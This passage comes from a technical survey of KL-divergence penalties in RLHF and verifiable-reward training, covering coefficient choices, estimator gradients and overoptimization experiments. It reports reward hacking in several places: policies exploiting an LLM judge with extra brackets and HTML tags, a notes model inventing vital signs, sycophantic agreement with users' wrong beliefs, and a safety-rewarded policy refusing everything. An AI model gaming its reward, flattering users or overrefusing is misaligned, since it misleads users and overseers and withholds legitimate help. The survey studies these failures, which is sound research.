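Choosing $K$ is no easier than choosing $\beta$. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a budget of 0.3 per token because helpfulness scores dropped across the tested models at about that value. For a 200-token response, this allows a total divergence of 60, which is far too large for the previous section's caps on bad responses to have any effect. The best budget also depends on the amount of comparison data, as the next section shows. A tighter budget does not correct the reward model either. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*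 (2026) points out, the developer still maximizes an imperfect reward, but over a smaller set of policies.

### Coefficients in published recipes

Two studies that trained on preference data tested several coefficients, and both found an intermediate one best. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) used a variant of DPO on a model with half a billion parameters. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) collected new preferences over three rounds. It changed the weight on exploration along with $\beta$, so its comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

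Training recipes for tasks with checkable answers use smaller values of $\beta$. *Euston* (2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true. It describes its coefficient as low and gives that as a reason to check the model's general abilities afterwards. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries and lowers $\beta$ in stages. *AGPO* (2026) and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) settle on zero for training models to solve reasoning problems.

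| Recipe | Feedback | $\beta$ | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data-dependent Exploration* | Preferences, online | 0.03 | One larger, one smaller |
| *Not All Preferences* | Preferences, fixed dataset | 0.01 | 0.001, 0.05, 0.1 |
| *ReToolSQL* | Checkable answers | 0.005, then 0.001 from step 40, then 0 from step 80 | 0 throughout |
| *Euston* | Checkable answers | 0.001 | – |
| *AGPO* | Checkable answers | 0 | 0.0005, 0.001 |
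| *Efficient Reasoning* | Checkable answers | 0 | – |

These numbers are not on a common scale, only partly because the reward models differ. Many of the recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has the same effect on an update as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.1 on one that it solves 1% of the time, so the penalty is five times weaker on the harder prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from DeepSeek, omits the division.

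Some developers also replace the reference policy with the current policy from time to time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that each round of training multiplies the policy by another factor $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{k\hat r/\beta}$, the same as after one round at $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ are therefore equivalent to one at $\beta = 0.01$. In the experiments, resetting the reference matched using a smaller $\beta$ in estimated reward but earned significantly more true reward. The formula assumes perfect optimization and cannot explain that difference.

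The code that computes the penalty matters as well. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained the same model on mathematics problems at $\beta=0.1$ and varied only how the code estimated the KL divergence and where it applied the penalty. Every version with a correct gradient outperformed a common version with a biased one. The biased version puts the following estimate for each sampled token into the training loss:

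$$\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad\rho=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

The average of this estimate is the KL divergence, but differentiating the estimate gives the wrong gradient. It weights each token's gradient by $1-\rho$, while the correct weight is $-\log\rho$. If the policy gives a token a thousandth of its reference probability, the two weights are $-999$ and $-6.9$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects this by multiplying the estimate by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the token. Differentiating the product gives the correct factor, $-\log\rho$.

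### Why recipes with verifiable rewards drop the penalty

If a program checks the answers without error, $\hat r=r^*$ and the error term in the bound at the start of this section disappears. The bias $\beta D$ remains, so the best choice is $\beta=0$. Lambert argues similarly that, in practice, verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The argument weakens if the verifier accepts wrong answers, as in the experiments of Moya and colleagues.

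Reasoning models may also need to move far from their initial policy. The paper on Wasserstein regret cites two 2025 projects that trained such models without a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues, who ran one of them, argued that developers need not suppress a large divergence when it improves reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

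Removing the KL penalty can produce only small measured gains. In *AGPO*, the model solved 30.1% of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest on a single try with $\beta=0$, compared with 28.5% with $\beta=0.001$. But without the penalty, performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

Removing the KL penalty has a drawback that the true-reward gap does not measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at $\beta=0$ the objective no longer refers to the original model, so the model can forget earlier abilities. If rewards are 0 or 1, any policy that always answers correctly is then optimal, including one that always gives the same answer. For any positive $\beta$, the optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities that the reference policy assigns to correct answers.

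The loss of variety can slow learning. In the *ReToolSQL* run without a penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off. With the staged penalty, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy continued to improve. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the data. Without it, GRPO failed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rose during training.

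A strong KL penalty can keep solutions diverse, but it can also reduce how many problems the model solves, depending on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared them with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight tries. Staying near the reference policy helped there because that policy was already diverse. On the MathIR task, the strongest penalty also gave more diversity than replay, but the model solved only 21% of problems within eight tries, compared with 82% for replay.

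Training agents that use tools over many turns has given developers another reason to drop the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 through K3 include neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose $\beta=0$.

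Lambert explains that the main danger in these systems is a mismatch between the policy that generates the data and the policy being updated. One program often generates responses while another trains the model, and the two can compute different probabilities for the same token. *Tmax* excludes tokens from the update when these probabilities differ too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* excludes below-average responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them.

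These methods limit each update but not the total distance from the reference policy. If every update made some response 5% more likely, 500 updates could make it forty billion times as likely. The guarantees that depend on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, including the caps on bad responses, therefore do not apply to training that limits only individual updates.

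## What do experiments show about KL penalties and true reward?

Nobody can measure either gap in ordinary RLHF, because both depend on the unknown $r^*$. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know the true reward or have a trusted substitute for it. Most report true reward without subtracting a KL penalty and compare the trained policy with the model it started from. This comparison amounts to a true-reward gap with the reference policy as comparator, so a negative gap means training helped.

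### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a large, fixed reward model and defined the true reward as its score, called the gold reward. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against the proxy and tracked both scores.

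Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels had no noise. They shifted and rescaled the gold reward so that the reference policy's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

This design makes true reward easy to measure throughout training. However, it excludes the consistent labeling mistakes in the flattery example, because whichever response the gold model scores higher is correct by definition.

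### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-$n$, they calculated the KL divergence from the reference policy as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

In both cases gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, these formulas fit the results well:

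$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: }\ d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the formulas and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

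Setting the derivatives to zero shows that gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply that gold reward falls back to the reference policy's level, the threshold for reward hacking, at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and $e^2\approx7.4$ times for reinforcement learning.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy would not produce this fall if the gold reward were also normal, and neither would the independent, light-tailed errors discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy's errors must have had some other structure.

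### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and varied the KL coefficient $\beta$. Gold reward depended only on the policy's divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, like stopping an unpenalized run early.

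The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. Because gold reward stayed the same, this extra score was all error.

Gao and colleagues report gold reward, but their result also constrains the regularized objective $J_\beta$, because two policies with the same true reward and the same KL divergence have the same value under $J_\beta$. If gold reward depends only on the KL divergence, the penalty can improve gold reward or $J_\beta$ only by changing the divergence at which training ends.

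Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift from the reference policy even at $\beta=0$. The experiment therefore compares different explicit penalties, but none of its runs was completely unrestrained.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same stage of optimization or overoptimization, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

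### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons and so has no proxy score to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They also tested IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

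GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. Models with a weak penalty often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The smallest model moved farthest from the reference policy and got worse almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data support a peak but do not determine the shape of the curve around it.

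Win rates measure true reward only if GPT-4's judgments approximate $r^*$. They also understate differences in quality, because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison can't raise its win rate much. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately the fitted policy ranked pairs of responses and how often its own summaries won, so a developer can't detect the decline from ranking accuracy alone.

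Huang and colleagues compared $\chi$PO with DPO on the same summarization task. This test concerns true reward and can show which algorithm writes better summaries at particular settings. It can't confirm their theorem, which describes how the loss depends on the number of comparisons and the comparator's coverage coefficient, and nobody knows that coefficient for an ideal summarizer.

### How much reward can M comparisons support?

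Gao and colleagues found that training proxy reward models on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. But they found no simple rule relating the constants in their curves to the size of the dataset.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule. In its model, the true reward of each possible response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses independently of their rewards, so its average true reward is $\mu$.

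The learner sees $M$ comparisons, chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt, and has a KL budget $K$. Averaged over the random rewards, its gain over the reference policy satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using the budget and once using the data. Because the rewards are normal, the earlier inequality for light-tailed rewards, with the best choice of $\beta$, shows that the budget limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same rate that Mroueh gives.

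For the data, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The learner knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Let $Z$ be the largest amount by which a suitable, compared response beats $\mu$, or zero if none does. The expected gain is at most $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. On average at most $2pM$ compared responses are suitable, so for every $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]\le1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

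Because the exponential function is convex, $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most the logarithm of the left side. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The argument never uses the labels. The bound would hold even if the learner knew the exact reward of every compared response, so label noise cannot affect it.

To show that such gains are possible, Aouad and colleagues select about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once. Without noise, this reveals their complete ranking. The policy then samples about $e^K$ of the suitable ones and gives the highest-ranked. When $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are both large, this gains about

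$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins achieves the same gain in the limit.

In this model, the data limit grows very slowly with more data. With $p=1$ and $\sigma=1$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from $M=600$ to $M=300{,}000$, raises the limit by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2.

This gain can grow while the gap to the best policy remains large. Suppose a trillion responses are suitable for a prompt. The best of them is about 7.1 standard deviations above average, so with 300,000 comparisons the true-reward gap to the best policy is still at least 1.9. The earlier $1/\sqrt n$ guarantees relied on a class of reward functions in which comparing some responses gives information about others, whereas the rewards here are independent.

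### How far the recommended budget goes

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization.

For normally distributed rewards, the regularized optimum has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. If the proxy's scores have the same distribution, a budget of $\log M$ corresponds to

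$$\beta=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log M}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, this falls from 0.28 at 600 comparisons to 0.20 at 300,000. The $1/\sqrt n$ rule from the previous section would divide $\beta$ by 22 over the same range.

The bounds on the gain agree to within a factor of about $\sqrt2$, but the exact budget is uncertain by a factor of about two because the gain depends on the square root of the budget. For $M=300{,}000$ and $p=1$, the upper bound stops rising at $K=13.3$ and the achievable gain at $K=6.7$. With best-of-$N$ sampling, these budgets correspond to about 1.6 million and 2,100 candidates, respectively. A developer would also have to estimate $p$, which depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

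The theorem also doesn't predict a decline beyond the budget. The proxy in the proof gives each response its average true reward, given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so on average, optimizing harder cannot lower true reward, and the gain levels off instead. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from proxies that estimate this average less accurately.

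### Testing the logarithmic rule

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured performance on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

For each proxy, they tried different values of $N$ in best-of-$N$ sampling and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and so approximates the optimum of the training objective. They then fitted $a+b\,f(M)$, with several choices of $f$, to the highest rewards from ten dataset sizes. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each fit explains, for four of their ten settings.

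| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With noiseless labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits have $R^2$ between 0.970 and 0.992. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, $R^2$ is between 0.947 and 0.963.

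This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ differs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of their range. $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while statistical tests favor the square root for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more prompts.

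The fits provide little evidence about what happens beyond the recommended budget. They use only the height of each peak, and Aouad and colleagues did not fit a rule for where the peak occurs or how steeply gold reward declines after it. The largest best-of-$N$ budget, $N=8{,}192$, has a KL divergence of 8.0. This is less than $\log M$ when $M$ exceeds about 3,000, so if $p$ is close to 1, most of the experiment stayed within the recommended budget.

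The measured gain is the increase in true reward over the reference policy, with $N$ or $\beta$ chosen where the gold reward peaks. A developer without a gold model could not choose them this way. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. Because reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-$n$, a budget of $\log M$ may stop a PPO run too soon.

### Penalties compared in training

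*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares KL penalties with gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared length of the policy gradient instead of restricting distance from the reference policy. This steers training toward flatter regions of the proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards often occur at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy causes a large drop in the proxy reward.

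At each update, the program computes the gradient, moves the model's weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients is used to reduce the gradient's length. In one set of experiments, this method increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The table gives win rates on the AlpacaFarm instruction-following dataset and accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All numbers are percentages.

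| Task and source of reward | Model | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
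| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The last row shows reward hacking. Without regularization, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as training raised the judge's scores. Policies trained against this judge learned to exploit it by adding excess brackets and new HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. With the rule-based check, which is harder to exploit, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points.

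The AlpacaFarm results are evidence against the idea that a KL penalty acts only as early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early based on the win rate during training, and the penalty still raised the win rate by four to nine points. We cannot tell from these win rates whether the penalty improved true reward at a fixed divergence or helped the run end at a better divergence.

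Resetting the reference policy did change the relationship between gold reward and divergence. On a summarization task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary, tuned KL penalty. But resets made almost no difference for one of the four models tested.

All these results concern true reward, as measured by a gold model, a judge or correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune $\beta$ on mathematics, so their results there do not show that gradient regularization beats the best possible KL penalty. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, and they warn that the proxy reward can be wrong even where it is flat.

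### When the penalty preserves mistakes

A small experiment shows how a KL penalty can lower accuracy even when the verifier is faulty. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model with 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Every answer had two digits, so they could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer.

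As with the earlier verifier, the optimum of the training objective preserves the relative probabilities of accepted answers, but ordinary training changes them because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If each wrong answer is accepted for only one problem, updates from the other 63 lower its probability, but if the same wrong answer is accepted for every problem, updates from all of them can raise it.

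Li and colleagues varied the KL coefficient when each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer. Without a penalty, wrong answers' share of the accepted probability fell by 10.4 percentage points, and accuracy reached 0.978. At $\beta=0.3$, that share returned to its starting level and accuracy was only 0.821. The true-reward gap to a perfect policy was therefore 0.179, compared with 0.022 without the penalty.

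The penalized run had apparently come close to the best policy under the verifier's reward minus the KL penalty. Applying the exponential formula to the distribution on which Li and colleagues trained the reference model gives that optimal policy an accuracy of about 0.82 at $\beta=0.3$. The optimal policy kept the wrong answers that unpenalized training would have removed.

The result depends on the step size and the pattern of errors. With steps ten times larger, unpenalized training in the same setting favored the wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 0.275. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, GRPO raised the wrong share by 66 points. Keeping the reference policy's proportions would have been better in both cases. These experiments cannot show which pattern is common in language models, because the model was small and the researchers planted the errors.

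### The same penalty with different labels

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, connect the two gaps more directly. They bound the regularized gap and then test their method by true reward. A developer has a cheap judge and can afford a few expert labels to correct it before training. If $\delta$ is the corrected judge's error, their bound is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(\delta),$$

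where $\rho$ is the distribution of responses sent to the experts. The factor $C$ measures how well $\rho$ covers the regularized optima for rewards between the corrected judge's and the true one. Apart from $C$, this matches the earlier second-order formula for the regularized gap.

To keep $C$ small, they use what they call envelope sampling: they label responses from a policy already optimized against the uncorrected judge and give extra weight to its rarer responses. The usual alternative is to label responses from the reference policy, but those responses seldom contain the mistakes that training will exploit.

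In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a stronger language model stood in for an expert. The judge favored notes with vital signs, even invented ones. With eight labeled notes from the reference policy, training lowered average quality from 0.651 to 0.563, and 19.8% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. With eight labeled notes from envelope sampling, average quality was 0.658, and 1.0% of notes contained that many. The comparison varied which notes were labeled, so it does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

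In their other experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues fixed the KL coefficient at 0.25 and calculated the optimal policy exactly, which removed any optimization error. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and could give only the correct answer or the user's. Optimizing against the original judge, which rewarded agreement, raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on responses from the reference policy, but was 2.1% after 256 labels from envelope sampling.

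## Which target should practitioners care about?

Most of the experiments above report true reward, while many of the theorems bound the regularized gap. Some researchers hold that developers want reward minus a KL penalty. Others want true reward and treat the penalty as a training aid. A third group would settle for a limit on how far the model moves, or a guarantee that it gets no worse. They disagree mainly about whether the KL penalty expresses a preference about how the model behaves or guards against errors in the reward model.

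### The case for the regularized objective

Xiong and colleagues argue that a language model has to give varied and faithful answers as well as high-reward ones, and that a policy that always gives the highest-reward response does badly on variety and faithfulness. Their example is a reward for safety. Refusing to answer is always safe, so a policy that maximizes this reward tends to refuse everything. They therefore include the KL penalty in the definition of success.

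In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that maximizing expected reward would be wrong even with a perfect reward function. If one text has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward produces only that text, which they call distribution collapse. A story generator trained this way would always tell the same story, which would make it a poor product even if that story were the best one possible.

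On their reading, the regularized optimum is a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the likelihood, and $\beta$ sets how much evidence one point of reward provides. In the first section's example, the prior odds of the better response are 1 to 9. At $\beta=0.5$, its one-point reward advantage multiplies those odds by $e^2\approx7.4$, giving 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45%.

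This view separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to approximate it. The regularized gap measures only the failure to approximate. The view also allows other kinds of target. For example, to stop a model from swearing, Korbak and colleagues would remove every response that contains a swear word and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If 2% of the reference policy's responses contain one, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only $-\log 0.98 \approx 0.02$, and the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities.

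The likelihood is the weak point of the Bayesian interpretation because the developer chooses $\beta$, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. More comparisons improve the estimate of $r$ but don't reduce the prior's influence, as more data ordinarily would. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

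Practitioners who adopt a regularized objective also have to choose the regularizer. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) defines the gap for a family of divergences, each with its own optimal policy. A policy can therefore have a gap of zero under one divergence and a positive gap under another.

Korbak and colleagues also argue from experience, noting that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty had produced repetitive, less fluent text, while methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning had worked well. The first point has weakened since 2022, because several training recipes for tasks with checkable answers now omit the penalty.

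### What a better reward can and cannot fix

The KL penalty can preserve a quality that labelers overlook if the reference policy already has it. Suppose labelers judge only safety, and their choices fit rewards of 0.9 for a safe, helpful answer, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. The reference policy gives a safe, helpful answer 93% of the time, a refusal 2% and an unsafe answer 5%.

At $\beta=0.1$ the regularized optimum gives the helpful answer 94% of the time and refuses about 6%. At $\beta=0.02$ it refuses 76% of the time, and without a penalty the best policy always refuses. So only a strong penalty protects helpfulness. As in the flattery example, the problem doesn't show up in either gap. Adding 0.2 to the reward of helpful answers fixes the problem, even at $\beta=0$.

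Helpfulness, fluency and safety are properties of a single response, so the reward can include them. If $r^*$ leaves them out, $J$ is the wrong goal, and subtracting a KL penalty at best hides the omission for some values of $\beta$.

Variety is different because it is a property of the whole distribution. $J(\pi)$ averages the rewards of single responses, so no mixture can beat the best single response. A reward function can at most make several responses tie, and a tie does not prevent training from collapsing onto one of them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, with a small enough step size and no KL penalty, a policy trained with GRPO or REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm) eventually puts all its probability on one response, even if several are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*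 (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, and proposes scaling by inverse probability to fix it.

A developer who wants variety therefore has good reason to add a term to expected reward. The KL penalty is a limited choice because it only keeps the reference policy's proportions among equally good answers and adds no variety.

Research on planning and reasoning tasks supports the same conclusion. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity if the base model is already capable, though it somewhat reduces training accuracy, and that it can limit a weak model's improvement. On a graph task in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, no tested KL coefficient balanced correctness and diversity as well as replay did.

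A small regularized gap doesn't always ensure variety either. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the direction of the divergence. Training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi^*_\beta)$, which penalizes a policy only mildly for missing some of the good answers. Suppose $\pi^*_\beta$ gives ten answers equal probability and the learned policy always gives the same one of them. The regularized gap is $\beta\log10$, which is 0.23 at $\beta=0.1$ but 0.0023 at $\beta=0.001$. A guarantee that the gap is at most 0.01 rules out losing even one of the ten answers at $\beta=0.1$, but it permits complete collapse at $\beta=0.001$, a value that some published recipes use.

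Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that in translation or summarization, a user may want only the best output rather than variety. They argue that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that sampling several answers and choosing the most common one often improves accuracy. But those benefits appear in the final answers, so a developer can measure them as the true reward of the whole system, including the sampling and voting.

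### The case for true reward

Users are affected by the responses they receive, not by the KL penalty itself. Misra and colleagues say that in many practical settings "we only care about the unregularized cost", which in their setting is the amount of editing. Their main theorems bound the regularized gap, but their experiments report only edit distance.

In one experiment, a language model played a user who edited summaries to suit hidden preferences. The original model's summaries needed 0.95 edits per token. Training with DPO raised this to 1.08, while combining DPO with imitation of the user's edits lowered it to 0.21. Both trained models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetition before scoring. DPO aims at the regularized optimum, but here it increased the editing needed and did not keep the text fluent.

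Misra and colleagues' theory suggests one way $\beta$ could matter to users. It assumes that a user's edits, applied repeatedly, would converge to the distribution $\pi^*_\beta$ for a known $\beta$, which would make the KL coefficient a property of the user. They construct a small example where this holds, but in their experiments they tuned $\beta$ on 200 held-out edits. Nobody has shown that real users edit this way.

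KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a change in policy matters to users. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and a new policy opens all of them that way but is otherwise the same. Its divergence from the reference is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The earlier policy, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1%, has a divergence of only 0.08. If that response is dangerous, users have far more reason to care about it than about the extra uses of "Certainly".

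Huang et al. and Nika et al. also measure success by true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the KL penalty as protection against errors in the reward model, and a penalty used for that purpose should not count toward the final score.

Training practice gives some support to this view. Xiong and colleagues note that methods that use the previous round's policy as the reference still target plain reward, because the updates accumulate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference in this way earned more true reward than using a lower $\beta$. Even *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which favors the Bayesian reading and argues that developers often don't want to maximize reward without limit, observes that explicit penalties make little difference in practice compared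 with stopping early.

### If the penalty stands in for uncertainty

As protection against reward-model errors, the KL penalty is crude. It depends on how far probabilities move, whether or not the reward model is uncertain about the responses involved. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a distribution $p$ over possible scores, which a developer could get by training several reward models. They derive two ways to turn this distribution back into one number:

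$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],\qquad \tilde r_{\text{robust}}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The Bayesian formula averages the likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible scores. The robust formula assumes an adversary who chooses a worse distribution of scores and incurs a penalty of $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$.

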